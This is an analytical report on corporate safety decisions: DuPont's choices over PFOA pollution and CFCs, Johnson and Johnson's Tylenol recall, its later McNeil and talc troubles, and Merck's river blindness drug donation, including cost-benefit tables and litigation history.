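In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains. The samples contained PFOA. Schmid dates the finding to 21 May, the day before the meeting, and names two public water systems, in Lubeck, West Virginia, and across the river in Little Hocking, Ohio.

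### The meeting

At least eleven officials met in Wilmington, Delaware, according to EWG, an environmental campaign group. Shapira and Zingales describe three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it and invest in reducing emissions, or keep using it without that investment. DuPont chose the third and more than doubled production.

In the memo, Schmid forecast that the legal and medical departments "will most likely take a position of total elimination" and that the product group would call this unaffordable. Schmid also expected DuPont to end its plants' emissions eventually, by a method yet to be developed that would not hurt the business. In a summary of an earlier version of their paper, Shapira and Zingales wrote that the business side overruled the legal and medical departments, which wanted to stop, but the memo does not record a final decision. DuPont's conduct over the following decades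 makes clear that it chose to go on without abatement, although nobody seems to have written that decision down.

According to the memo, the managers agreed that low-level exposure posed no health hazard and that the deciding issues were corporate image and corporate liability. They meant only the liability that further releases would add, since "we are already liable for the past 32 years of operation". Schmid wrote that the available remedies threatened the long-term viability of the Teflon powder business, but that their costs were small from a wider corporate viewpoint.

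Meanwhile, the engineers were planning an expansion that would raise PFOA air emissions from 16,000 to 25,200 pounds a year. The draft design included a small new exhaust system to capture most of the PFOA in one concentrated stream, which would initially be released untreated through the stack. The system would reduce workers' exposure inside the plant and make treatment easier to add later.

### Was it profitable to pollute?

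Shapira and Zingales ask whether DuPont's choice served its shareholders. A company that cares only about profit will pay for abatement if

probability of detection × (legal sanctions + reputational loss) > cost of abatement

All the amounts must be converted to their value on the same date, because a dollar owed decades later was worth less in 1984 than a dollar in hand.

DuPont's engineers estimated that an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales discount the running costs at 5.6 percent, which is a 9.8 percent interest rate minus 4.2 percent expected inflation. At that rate, paying $1 million a year forever costs the same as paying $1 million/0.056, or nearly $18 million, at once. Adding the construction cost gives their figure of $18.8 million.

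| Item | How Shapira and Zingales estimate it | Value in 1984 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Profits at stake | $100–200 million a year until 2013 | 760–1,500 |
| Incinerator | $1 million, plus $1 million a year | 18.8 |
| Harm to health | Six diseases among 70,000 neighbours | At least 369 |
| Legal sanctions | Fines and settlements up to 2017 | About 100 |

The health figure covers only people in the six nearest water districts. It multiplies the extra cases of disease, such as 21 more kidney cancers a year, by the cost of treatment and, for fatal diseases, by a value of $3.6 million per life. It leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of people who survived. The estimate may be too high, but preventing just over 5 percent of the harm would have made the incinerator worth its cost to society.

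In 2005 DuPont settled a class action over drinking water for a reported $107 million and agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring valued at about $350 million. That year it also paid $16.5 million to settle the EPA's case over its failure to report what it knew. In 2017 it settled about 3,500 personal injury claims for $670 million. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8 percent a year, the 2005 payments come to about $66 million and the 2017 payment to about $31 million.

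With no reputational loss, DuPont's shareholders would have gained from the incinerator only if the probability of detection was above about 19 percent (18.8/100). The harm to health enters this calculation only through the sanctions. The profits from Teflon do not enter it, because DuPont would have kept them with an incinerator too. Shapira and Zingales attribute the profit figure to the meeting memo. A scan of Schmid's text and charts contains no such number, so its basis is uncertain, but the 19 percent does not depend on it.

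The result depends on several other assumptions. The incinerator would have treated only the exhaust from the Teflon dryers, not the discharges to water, and DuPont would still have owed something for its releases before 1984, as the managers recognised. The incinerator would therefore have saved the company only part of the $100 million. The interest rate also matters. Shapira and Zingales use the rate on three-month Treasury bills in their text but give a rate of 13.5 percent for ten-year debt in an appendix. The ten-year rate seems a better match for sanctions that came decades later.

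The bill has also grown since 2017. In 2023 DuPont and two companies it had split off, Chemours and the farming business Corteva, agreed to pay $1.185 billion to US water systems. In 2025 the three companies agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years. Those agreements also cover related chemicals and other sites, so only part of the money belongs in this calculation.

| Assumption changed | Break-even probability of detection |
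|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Interest rate of 13.5 percent | 27% |
| Incinerator avoids only half the sanctions | 38% |
| No money for the health study and monitoring | 39% |
| 2023 and 2025 settlements added in full | 13% |
| Reputational loss of $100 million in 1984 money | 9% |

In most of these versions, a manager concerned only with shareholders would not have bought the incinerator unless detection seemed fairly likely. A manager who expected serious damage to DuPont's reputation might have bought it even if detection seemed much less likely.

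### How likely was detection?

A manager in 1984 had good reason to think discovery was unlikely. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, presumed that chemicals already on the market were safe. The EPA could demand tests of such a chemical only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice it depended on manufacturers for that evidence, which they seldom volunteered. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

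Shapira and Zingales add that DuPont's bill depended on four unlikely events. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, took the case of the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. DuPont's lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving that they were ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 residents, which allowed an independent panel to link PFOA to six diseases. If each event had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

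That last step is weak because it gives only the odds of the particular route by which the evidence came out, and a leak or a curious regulator might also have exposed the releases. Three of the four events also affected how much DuPont paid more than whether anyone found out. A manager could still reasonably have put the risk below 19 percent. But Shapira and Zingales cannot tell what probability the managers had in mind, and Schmid's memo contains no estimate. The calculation shows that skipping the incinerator was probably a good bet for shareholders, but not whether anyone at DuPont worked out the odds.

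### Two chemicals on one timeline

DuPont was handling both chemicals throughout the 1980s and early 1990s.

| Year | CFCs | PFOA |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Research on substitutes has almost stopped | DuPont moves women out of the PFOA unit |
| 1984 | Research remains near zero | DuPont finds PFOA in public water and expands production |
| 1986 | DuPont backs a worldwide limit on emissions | 3M advises incineration or a commercial landfill, and DuPont uses neither |
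| 1988 | DuPont announces its exit | DuPont learns that PFOA causes cancer in animals |
| 1991 | DuPont brings its end date forward to 1996 | Executives decline to fund a health study |
| 2002 | Production for rich countries has ended | DuPont begins making PFOA itself |

DuPont avoided new research on PFOA while it was accepting the science on ozone. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, but executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". DuPont had set a guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in the community's water. When its tests found more than that, it raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion and switched to an outside laboratory whose results were about half as high. The Pop History Dig describes a television advertisement that DuPont ran in the same period, which set footage of leaping dolphins and clapping sea lions to the *Ode to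 Joy*.

It is hard to tell how far the same people were responsible for DuPont's conduct on both CFCs and PFOA. Shapira and Zingales found no sign in the documents that DuPont's directors or chief executives took part in the PFOA decisions. Heckert, who led the company out of CFCs, was a vice-chairman in 1984, but there is no evidence that he attended the May meeting. Some less senior people were probably involved in both. In 1994 a memo about PFOA's effects went out in numbered copies, which recipients had to return for shredding. The first addressee was J. P. Glas, apparently the Joseph Glas who had signed DuPont's 1986 statement on CFCs.

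### 3M's exit

In May 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA and PFOS, a closely related chemical used in its Scotchgard fabric protector. No regulation required this, and 3M was giving up an established business, so the announcement looked like the same kind of costly voluntary safety action as DuPont's exit from CFCs.

3M's phase-out was less voluntary than it looked. Shapira and Zingales trace the announcement to a 3M employee who had reported concerns about the chemicals to the regulator. The EPA called the phase-out voluntary but said it followed negotiations with the company. 3M could therefore no longer keep the concerns private when it acted, and staying in the business would have exposed it to regulation and lawsuits.

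3M had also long known about the hazard. In 1978 it told DuPont that workers exposed to such chemicals had raised levels of fluorine in their blood. The same year, it abandoned a study of PFOS in rhesus monkeys after 20 days because all the exposed animals had died. The public learned of that result through a lawsuit Minnesota brought decades later. In 2006, 3M paid the EPA a penalty of about $1.5 million for filing reports late or not at all.

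3M had not been open about its chemicals, so its exit was not a reliable sign of openness. The exit did correctly predict that 3M would stop making PFOA. But 3M kept making other chemicals from the same family, known as PFAS, and did not announce until December 2022 that it would stop making those too. In 2023 it agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion to American water systems.

3M's announcement was much more useful as evidence about the chemical. It led Bilott to suspect that DuPont was also using PFOA, and that PFOA had killed the Tennants' cattle. DuPont had even better information, since it had its own toxicology files as well as 3M's example, but it began making PFOA itself.

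### The companies' replies

DuPont says on its website that it started making PFOA in 2002 to keep supplying customers with critical uses, because no replacement existed. It also says that the available science gave it no reason to expect harm to health, that its permits allowed its waste disposal, that "at no point did DuPont ever knowingly harm anyone", and that it led a voluntary EPA programme to eliminate PFOA by 2015.

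The lack of a replacement counts in DuPont's favour, and Schmid's 1984 memo records a consensus that low exposure was safe. But DuPont learned of the cancer results in 1988 and still turned down the study that its scientists wanted. A permit is also a weak defence when the regulator that granted it knew almost nothing about the chemical. Shapira and Zingales argue that senior managers, faced with uncertainty, repeatedly chose to keep producing and to leave the uncertainty unresolved. They do not claim that the managers set out to hurt anyone.

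DuPont now refers questions about PFOA to Chemours, which it spun off in July 2015, shortly before losing the first personal injury trial. Chemours took over businesses that had brought in 19 percent of DuPont's sales, along with 62 percent of its environmental liabilities and 174 polluted sites, according to The Intercept's *DuPont May Dodge Toxic Lawsuits by Pulling a Disappearing Act* (2016). Shapira and Zingales do not argue that the litigation was the main reason for the spin-off. In 2019 Chemours sued DuPont, alleging that DuPont had grossly understated the liabilities it was passing on. The companies agreed in 2021 to share the costs.

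### Why the CFC exit was a poor guide

CFCs were a public issue by 1988, so DuPont won praise for giving them up. The Wall Street Journal was still crediting Heckert with the decision in an obituary more than twenty years later. But only DuPont and 3M knew about the PFOA in the water. An incinerator would have won DuPont no praise, because the company could not have explained its purpose without telling two towns that they had been drinking water containing PFOA.

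Leaving CFCs also gave DuPont substitutes to sell, but burning PFOA would have given it nothing to sell. The engineers considered scrubbing the chemical out of the exhaust instead, which would have cost $5 million for development and equipment and $2.5 million a year to run. Scrubbing might have covered its costs if the recovered PFOA was fit for use, but there was no guarantee that it would.

Public exposure alone does not seem to have been enough to change DuPont's behaviour after 2000. By 2002, 3M had withdrawn from PFOA production and residents had sued over their drinking water, yet DuPont began making PFOA itself that year. It committed to a phase-out only in 2006 or 2007, as part of the EPA programme. Shapira and Zingales date its last use of PFOA to 2013, when it switched to GenX, a chemical from the same family that is supposed to be less persistent. DuPont had followed the same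 pattern with its refrigerants.

The wider environmental programme that Woolard launched in 1989 fits this account fairly well. Rome's *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* reports that using less energy and material saved DuPont billions of dollars, while its attempt to build new businesses on greener products disappointed Wall Street. Some employees gave part of the credit to Greenpeace's protests and to the first Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants must declare their emissions of listed chemicals. PFOA was not listed until 2020. DuPont did make progress, but mostly where cutting waste saved money or where outsiders could see the figures. On PFOA, Rome relies on journalists and on a 2017 version of Shapira and Zingales's paper, so his account does not independently confirm theirs.

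Another possible explanation is that DuPont had no single attitude to safety. One division made refrigerants and another made Teflon, and each had its own managers and profits to protect. The company was also much more careful with its own workers, whom it monitored and reassigned, than with people outside the plant who drank the same chemical. An outsider could not have inferred the Teflon managers' conduct from the Freon managers' decision unless both groups answered to someone who knew about both chemicals and cared about harm, and there is no sign of such a person in the documents.

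The incinerator would have been much better evidence of care than the CFC exit. Running it would have cost at most a third of what DuPont spent each year on CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. It was worth buying for a company that cared about its neighbours' health, and probably not for one that considered only its own losses, so it nearly meets the separating condition. But in 1988 nobody outside DuPont and 3M knew there was any PFOA to burn.

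## Did the 1982 Tylenol recall predict how Johnson and Johnson behaved later?

In autumn 1982, seven people died after someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, America's leading painkiller, in Chicago shops. The manufacturer, Johnson and Johnson, bought back about 31 million bottles across the United States, and business schools still teach the recall as a model of corporate conscience. Unlike DuPont when it withdrew CFCs, the company had no new patented substitute to sell. Its later record is easier to check than most because inspectors, prosecutors and trial lawyers have examined it.

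### The first week

Mary Kellerman, aged 12, died on the morning of 29 September 1982, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022), and six more people in the Chicago area died over the following days. Moore's *The fight to save Tylenol*, published in Fortune in November 1982, reconstructed Johnson and Johnson's response, largely from interviews with the company's executives.

Johnson and Johnson learned of the deaths on Thursday, when a reporter called for comment. Its chairman, James Burke, sent an executive named David Collins by helicopter to Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, where the subsidiary McNeil made Tylenol. Chicago police drove through the streets broadcasting warnings over loudspeakers, as HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) recounts, and a New York pharmacy was already removing Tylenol from its shelves. The company first recalled only the lot that had poisoned the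 first victims. It also stopped making Extra-Strength Tylenol, according to EBSCO's *Seven People Die After Taking Cyanide-Laced Tylenol*.

Early on Friday, Collins heard that the sixth victim's capsules came from a different McNeil plant, in Texas. It was unlikely that anyone had poisoned capsules at both plants, so the tampering must have happened in Chicago. Collins told Moore that his only thought at the time was "now I've got two lots to recall instead of one".

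On 4 October, Burke met the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in Washington. By then he favoured recalling every Extra-Strength capsule, but both agencies advised him not to rush. The FBI feared that a recall would show the poisoner he could humble a major corporation, and the FDA thought it might frighten more people than it reassured. The next day, after an apparent copycat poisoning with strychnine in California, the FDA agreed that Burke had to recall all Tylenol capsules nationwide.

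### Was the recall voluntary?

No law required the recall. *J&J, FDA leaders take heat for 'phantom' recall* (Perrone, 2010) reports that even in 2010 the FDA could not order a company to recall a drug. On the Monday, advice from two federal agencies had also given Burke a respectable reason to wait, which a careless chairman would have gladly used. His decision not to wait is the best evidence that he cared about more than the brand, though Moore's account of the agencies' advice comes from Burke himself.

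Johnson and Johnson was slower and less bold than in the popular version of the story, which the crisis adviser James Lukaszewski calls a "fairy tale", according to Ferpi's *Fortune lauds Tylenol PR*. SuperSummary's guide to *No More Tears*, a 2025 book by the journalist Gardiner Harris, describes the quick recall as a myth that makes the company seem honest and reliable. PR Watch's *Crisis Management "Gold Standard" Actually Tinny* reports that the company first recalled two batches around Chicago and went further only after another attempted poisoning. The recall of capsules, which made up 35 to 40 percent of the Tylenol line, left tablets on sale.

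Some of the criticism goes too far. PR Watch repeats a charge that Burke responded to the news by calling a staff meeting for the following Monday, but according to Moore, he sent people to McNeil and Chicago on the first day. Recalling only single lots at first was also reasonable while all the known deaths were in one city.

After the California case, Johnson and Johnson had little choice. Shops were removing the capsules anyway, and within two weeks of the first deaths the House of Representatives was holding a hearing on whether to require tamper-resistant packaging. The company would probably have had to withdraw the old capsules fairly soon, so Burke's decision may have brought the withdrawal forward by only a few days or weeks.

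### What the recall cost

The company put the cost of the recall at $100 million before tax, most of it for buying the bottles back and shipping them for disposal. It earned 51 cents a share that quarter, down from 78 cents a year earlier. Tylenol had supplied about 7 percent of the company's sales and 15 to 20 percent of its profit in 1981.

Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35 percent to 7 percent, then recovered to 30 percent by mid-1983 and 35 percent by the end of that year, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The poisonings caused most of the fall, and Johnson and Johnson would have lost many of those customers whatever it did. Accounts of the recall often overstate the company's sacrifice by including this lost business. The net cost of the recall is the $100 million minus whatever the company gained by recalling the capsules instead of leaving them on sale.

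The recall would have paid for itself if it had brought Tylenol extra sales equal to about 10 percent of the painkiller market for three years. This rough estimate assumes that the market was worth $1.1 billion a year, midway between Moore's figure and Wharton's, and that Tylenol earned 30 cents before tax on each dollar of sales. At that margin, the company would have needed about $333 million in extra sales to recover $100 million, or $111 million a year.

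The recall may have cost the company well below $100 million, because much of the recalled stock was already hard to sell. In a company survey, 61 percent of Tylenol users said they were unlikely to buy Extra-Strength capsules again. If 61 percent of the stock was unsaleable, and shops would have demanded refunds for it anyway, the recall added only $39 million to the company's costs. The table shows how many points of market share the recall had to be worth, on average over three years, to break even.

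| Assumed profit per dollar of sales | If the recall cost $100 million | If it added only $39 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15 points | 6 points |
| 30 cents | 10 points | 4 points |

Tylenol regained 28 percentage points of market share in little more than a year. The recall was not the only cause, since the company also introduced new packaging and sent 2,259 salespeople to win over doctors and pharmacists. But the recovery would have been much harder with suspect capsules still in the shops, so the recall could easily have accounted for 10 of those points.

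Burke also had to consider the rest of the company, and he told Moore that he worried about how to protect its name. Before the poisonings, fewer than 1 percent of consumers knew that Johnson and Johnson owned Tylenol, but afterwards more than 47 percent did. The company put its own name on relatively few products, such as Band-Aids and baby products, which depended heavily on parents' trust.

In October 1982 nobody could be sure that Johnson and Johnson would recover the cost of the recall. Burke later said that many people in the company thought Tylenol was finished. Other executives were more hopeful, and one told Moore that Tylenol would still lead the market even if it recovered only half its sales. On balance, the recall looks like a risky investment with a good expected return. A careless firm that owned the same brand would probably have recalled it too, though its chairman might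 not have argued for a recall on the Monday, when the FBI and the FDA were advising Burke to wait. The recall should therefore raise an observer's opinion of Johnson and Johnson only a little.

### The second poisoning

In February 1986 a New York woman died after taking two Tylenol capsules containing cyanide. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride* reports that the company alerted the big retail chains and cancelled its advertising, and that Burke spoke to the press within 24 hours. Soon afterwards the company stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules and offered solid caplets instead.

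The 1982 recall correctly predicted the company's response to another poisoning. The hazard was the same and equally public, and Burke was still in charge.

Johnson and Johnson went back to selling capsules after 1982, even though capsules can be opened and refilled, which makes them much easier to poison than tablets. Capsules were more profitable. An Extra-Strength capsule sold for about 5½ cents, a penny more than a tablet, and a Merrill Lynch analyst told Moore that capsules had done "wonders" for revenue. The company, like the rest of the industry, trusted the new packaging to make capsules safe. Giving up capsules in 1982 would have been a harder choice than the recall and better evidence that the company put safety ahead of sales.

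### McNeil's quality failures

In May 2008 McNeil's customers began to complain that some Tylenol products smelled musty. A chemical in treated wooden pallets had contaminated the packaging, and it could cause nausea and stomach pain. The company had 76 complaints that year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Tylenol recall 2010, a corporate icon stumbles* (2010). It tested the drugs and packaging in September 2008 but not the factory. It began a recall only in November 2009 and did not extend it to other medicines with the same problem until January 2010. The Monitor contrasts those twenty months with the six days the company took to recall Tylenol in 1982.

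Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's second-in-command, testified that McNeil should have told the agency about the complaints within three days but let about a year pass without fully investigating them (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2011). In February 2010 the FDA took the unusual step of summoning executives from Johnson and Johnson itself to discuss whether McNeil had a culture of compliance.

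That meeting also covered what became known as the phantom recall. McNeil had discovered that some Motrin, another painkiller, did not dissolve properly, so patients might not get the right dose. The company hired contractors to buy the packets from shops. They had written instructions to "simply act like a regular customer" and not to mention a recall. If anyone asked, they were to say their employer was checking the distribution chain. The FDA learned of this after a state pharmacy board raised the alarm, and insisted on a proper recall. About 88,000 packets were involved.

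The secret purchases meet the definition of a costly voluntary safety action used for the other cases, because they cost money, took a faulty drug off the shelves, and were made without a legal order. But they did nothing for people who had already taken Motrin home. Only a public announcement could have warned those customers, and McNeil avoided the embarrassment of making one.

The FDA shares some of the blame. Johnson and Johnson told the agency in April 2009 about the plan to buy back the pills, but the agency didn't ask for a recall until July. Sharfstein told Congress that this was too slow, but that he had seen no sign that the FDA knew about the deception. William Weldon, Johnson and Johnson's chief executive, called the episode "not one of our finer moments". Colleen Goggins, who ran the consumer business, testified in May 2010 that she did not know of the instructions to hide the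 plan from shop staff, but in September she acknowledged that the company had written them.

The largest recall came on 30 April 2010, when McNeil withdrew more than 136 million bottles of liquid medicine for infants and children after finding metal and other particles in some of them. This was over four times as many bottles as in 1982, but it is weak evidence of how careful McNeil was, since the company was correcting its own mistakes.

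The danger was much smaller than in 1982. FDA scientists judged the risk remote and had found no evidence that the faults had seriously harmed any child. McNeil shut down production a few days before the inspectors arrived, but it had known about the particles for about a year. The US Department of Justice's *McNeil-PPC Inc. Pleads Guilty* describes a complaint of 1 May 2009 about black specks in a bottle of Infants' Tylenol. The specks contained nickel and chromium, yet McNeil did not carry out its formal procedure for finding and fixing the cause, either then or on numerous other occasions when it found metal in the same product. By the time of the 2010 inspection, 30 batches had problems with particles.

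In 2015 McNeil pleaded guilty to selling adulterated medicine, paid a $20 million fine and forfeited $5 million. It committed the offence at Fort Washington, the same site Collins had flown to during the Tylenol crisis in 1982.

### The talc litigation

The risk of asbestos in Johnson and Johnson's baby powder predated the Tylenol murders. The powder was made of talc, a soft mineral that can occur in the same rock as asbestos. Moore mentions that executives still resented a press report from nine years earlier, which he calls misleading, that suggested asbestos had contaminated some of the powder.

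Tens of thousands of people have since sued the company. Some have mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the organs, and many more have ovarian cancer. Johnson and Johnson denies that its talc contained asbestos or caused either disease.

The plaintiffs in the mesothelioma cases accuse Johnson & Johnson of hiding what it knew. In December 2025 a Baltimore jury awarded Cherie Craft $59.84 million in compensation and $1.5 billion in punitive damages, according to The Daily Record's *Baltimore jury hits Johnson & Johnson with record $1.5B talc cancer judgment* (2025). In a statement carried by Claims Journal (2025), Craft's lawyer said the jury had heard that the company kept decades of evidence of asbestos from regulators, doctors and customers. This is the plaintiff's summary of the internal evidence, and the company said it would appeal.

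Judges have not always accepted the accusation. In March 2026 a Los Angeles judge struck out $950 million in punitive damages in another mesothelioma case. According to Mealey's *J&J Prevails In Effort To Erase $950M Punitive Damages Talc Verdict* (2026), she found that the family had proved the talc caused the illness but not that the company acted with malice or had a duty to disclose. She also thought misconduct by the family's lawyers had probably inflated the award.

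Other recent results are just as mixed. A Minnesota judge upheld a $65.5 million verdict (Law360, *J&J Fails To Undo $65.5M Verdict In Minn. Talc Cancer Case*), and in July 2026 an Illinois appeals court upheld a $45 million verdict (Bilyk, 2026, *Court OKs $45M verdict in talc asbestos case*). That September, a Massachusetts jury found that the powder had not caused a woman's fatal cancer but should have carried a warning (Fisher, 2026, *J&J wins trial over Massachusetts woman's talc lawsuit*). Another Massachusetts jury soon awarded $1.9 million after finding that the talc had caused a user's mesothelioma but not the user's death (Law360, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*).

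The company has done better against the ovarian cancer claims. By March 2025 it had won, by its own count, 16 of the 17 cases tried in the previous eleven years. In one defeat, however, a jury awarded billions of dollars to 22 women.

To limit such losses, Johnson and Johnson tried three times to move the claims into a bankruptcy court. It used the Texas two-step, in which a solvent company puts its liabilities into a new subsidiary and only the subsidiary files for bankruptcy. The company offered $8.9 billion over 25 years in the second attempt, in 2023, and about $8 billion in the third, in 2024. It said that 83 percent of claimants supported the last plan, but the judge estimated that at least half of those votes were invalid, according to RTTNews' *Johnson & Johnson Stock Drops*. Courts dismissed all three cases, but the cases held up the lawsuits for more than three years.

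This resembles DuPont's transfer of its environmental liabilities to Chemours. To its credit, though, Johnson and Johnson agreed to keep the American and Canadian talc liabilities when it spun off its consumer business as Kenvue in 2023.

In July 2026 the federal judge overseeing most of the ovarian cancer cases ordered the plaintiffs to show why he should not dismiss their cases. Their lawyers had withdrawn the experts who were to testify in two test cases that talc had caused those women's cancers. Five days later the company agreed to pay about $5.5 billion to settle some 76,000 claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026). That is about $72,000 per claim. The agreement takes effect only if 95 percent of the claimants accept it, and it does not cover future cases.

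Johnson and Johnson (2026) presented the judge's order as confirmation that the claims lack scientific merit. The order was narrower, since a plaintiff can fail to prove that talc caused her own cancer even if talc raises the risk for women in general. Beasley Allen Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs, points out that the World Health Organization's cancer agency has raised its rating of the cancer risk of genital talc use to "probable".

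Johnson and Johnson stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023, and switched to cornstarch. It calls the worldwide withdrawal a commercial decision. The company faced thousands of lawsuits and had a cheap substitute, so the withdrawal was not evidence of unusual care.

How badly the talc record reflects on the company depends on what its managers knew. If they believed the powder was free of asbestos, defending it for decades was not careless, even if they were wrong. If the plaintiffs are right that the company hid evidence of asbestos, its conduct was much like that in the PFOA case. Courts have upheld several findings that the powder caused mesothelioma but disagree about whether the company concealed the danger. McNeil's guilty plea is therefore firmer evidence against the company than the talc cases, even though the harm alleged in those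 cases is far worse.

### Why the recall was a poor guide

The three cases differ in who was to blame, who knew and who was in charge.

| | Tylenol, 1982 | McNeil, 2008–2010 | Talc |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the hazard** | An unknown poisoner | McNeil's own factories | The company's own product, though it denies any hazard |
| **Who knew** | Almost everyone within days | McNeil first, then the FDA and the public | Disputed |
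| **Chief executive** | Burke | Weldon | Several, including both |
| **Time to full withdrawal** | 6 days from the first death | 20 months from the first musty smell | 47 years from the press report to withdrawal in the United States |

In 1982 Johnson and Johnson was the victim of a crime. Johnson and Johnson's surveys found that 94 percent of consumers had heard that the poisonings involved Tylenol, and that 87 percent of Tylenol users understood that the manufacturer was not responsible. The company could be open without admitting fault, and it could not have kept the deaths quiet.

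McNeil's managers told Collins on the first day that they kept no cyanide on the premises. He soon discovered that a laboratory next to the factory used it for testing, and the company told reporters the next morning. The disclosure is only modest evidence of honesty, because a reporter or detective might have found the cyanide anyway.

In 2009, by contrast, McNeil had made the faulty Motrin itself, and few people outside the company knew about it. A public recall would have revealed a mistake that customers might never have noticed. The 1982 recall could not show how the company would behave under those conditions, because in 1982 the company did not have to choose between safety and keeping its own mistake private.

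Burke's departure in 1989 may explain part of the difference. Weldon became chief executive only in 2002, two decades after the recall, and a firm's character can change in that time. But new leadership cannot explain the talc case, because the company sold talc-based baby powder throughout Burke's tenure, which began in 1976. He acted quickly over Tylenol but did not withdraw the powder, though it is unclear what he knew about it.

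Johnson and Johnson's structure may matter more. In 1982 the company owned 149 others and gave them wide freedom, and Moore writes that it would normally have left McNeil to deal with a problem alone. Burke took over because this problem threatened the whole group. He told Moore that it was hard to persuade McNeil's people that he did not care what the solution cost. The recall was therefore much stronger evidence about Burke and his headquarters than about McNeil's managers, who would go on deciding how to handle everyday complaints without supervision from headquarters.

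## Did Merck's gift of Mectizan predict its conduct over Vioxx?

Johnson and Johnson's recall protected a brand that supplied up to a fifth of its profit. In 1987 the drug company Merck promised to give away Mectizan, its brand of ivermectin, to everyone who needed it for river blindness, even though the donation would bring in no sales. It continued the donation while it launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and kept promoting it after the company's own trial had found an excess of heart attacks.

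### The gift

River blindness, or onchocerciasis, comes from a parasitic worm spread by blackflies that breed in fast-flowing rivers. Adult worms live for a decade or more in lumps under the skin, where the females release huge numbers of microscopic larvae. The larvae travel through the skin and eyes, and the inflammation when they die causes severe itching, disfigured skin and eventually blindness. Ivermectin clears the larvae and stops the females releasing more for several months. It leaves most adult worms alive, so people need a dose at least once a year until the worms die of old age.

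Merck was developing ivermectin for animals when one of its scientists, William Campbell, suggested in 1978 that it might work against river blindness in people. Human trials began in Dakar in 1981, according to Merck. *Growth, Challenges, and Solutions over 25 Years of Mectizan* (Lawrence, Sodahlon and colleagues, 2015) explains that until then the only way to control the disease was to attack the flies that spread it.

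Roy Vagelos had backed the research as head of Merck's laboratories and was chief executive by the time the drug was ready. According to Edmans's *Grow the Pie*, Vagelos sought outside money first and used Merck's own funds only when nobody else would pay. On 21 October 1987 he announced that Merck would supply the drug free, "as much as needed, for as long as needed".

Merck has kept that promise for 39 years. The programme approved 62.2 million treatments for river blindness in 2005, according to Alleman, Twum-Danso and Thylefors (2006) in *The Mectizan® Donation Program*. *Implications of global health funding patterns* reports that it now reaches more than 300 million people a year and has shipped over 14 billion tablets. The later figures include treatment for lymphatic filariasis, another worm disease, which Merck added in 1998.

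At least five countries have eliminated river blindness. The World Health Organization (WHO) verified this for Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Guatemala between 2013 and 2016, and for Niger, the first in Africa, in January 2025. Efforts elsewhere were continuing in November 2026, when WHO held the webinar *Strengthening Blackfly Surveillance for the Onchocerciasis Endgame* (2026) on monitoring the flies that spread the disease.

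### What the gift cost Merck

Merck pays to make the tablets, ship them and clear them through the port of entry. *The Contributions of Onchocerciasis Control and Elimination Programs* reports that the company values each tablet at $1.50, which put the first twenty years of donations at over $2 billion. But the patients could never have paid $1.50 a tablet, so Merck lost almost no sales by donating them. Its real expense was manufacture and transport, which presumably cost much less.

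Tax relief may have reduced that expense further. American law lets a company that donates inventory to charities for the ill or needy deduct up to twice what the goods cost to make. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate in force from 1993 to 2017, the full deduction would have returned 70 percent of the manufacturing cost. It is unclear whether Merck's tablets, which it makes in the Netherlands, qualified.

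Merck also gained goodwill. Vagelos has said that the gift helped the company recruit scientists, and the Wharton School teaches the decision in a business ethics course, according to Penn Today. It is harder to say how much of Merck's reputation came from the gift. *Fortune* ranked Merck as America's most admired company for seven years in a row, but the first ranking appeared in January 1987, nine months before Merck announced the gift.

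The decision still carried risks. Edmans points out that investors might have sold their shares or pressed the board to dismiss Vagelos. An unexpected side effect in people could have damaged sales of the animal drug. *Profitable gifts* (Collins, 2004) describes moral and financial debates inside the company.

The gift was probably a net cost to Merck, but a small one for a company of its size. A firm that cared only about its image might have made it too. The open-ended promise was more informative than the first shipments, because it committed Merck to decades of spending and made stopping embarrassing. DuPont made no such promise about its research into CFC substitutes, which lapsed within a few years.

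### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen block both COX-2, an enzyme that drives inflammation and pain, and COX-1, a related enzyme that protects the stomach lining and helps blood to clot. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks only COX-2, so Merck expected it to relieve pain with less stomach bleeding. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

Researchers already had reason to worry about Vioxx's effect on the heart. In 1997, a Merck-funded study by the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald found that the drug interfered with a hormone that thins the blood and relaxes blood vessels. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* reports that FitzGerald had to resist requests to tone down the conclusion, although Merck did follow up the finding.

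Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took one of the two drugs for a median of nine months. The dose of Vioxx was twice the maximum approved for long-term use. Ulcers, bleeding and similar events affected 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen, so the risk on Vioxx was roughly half that on naproxen.

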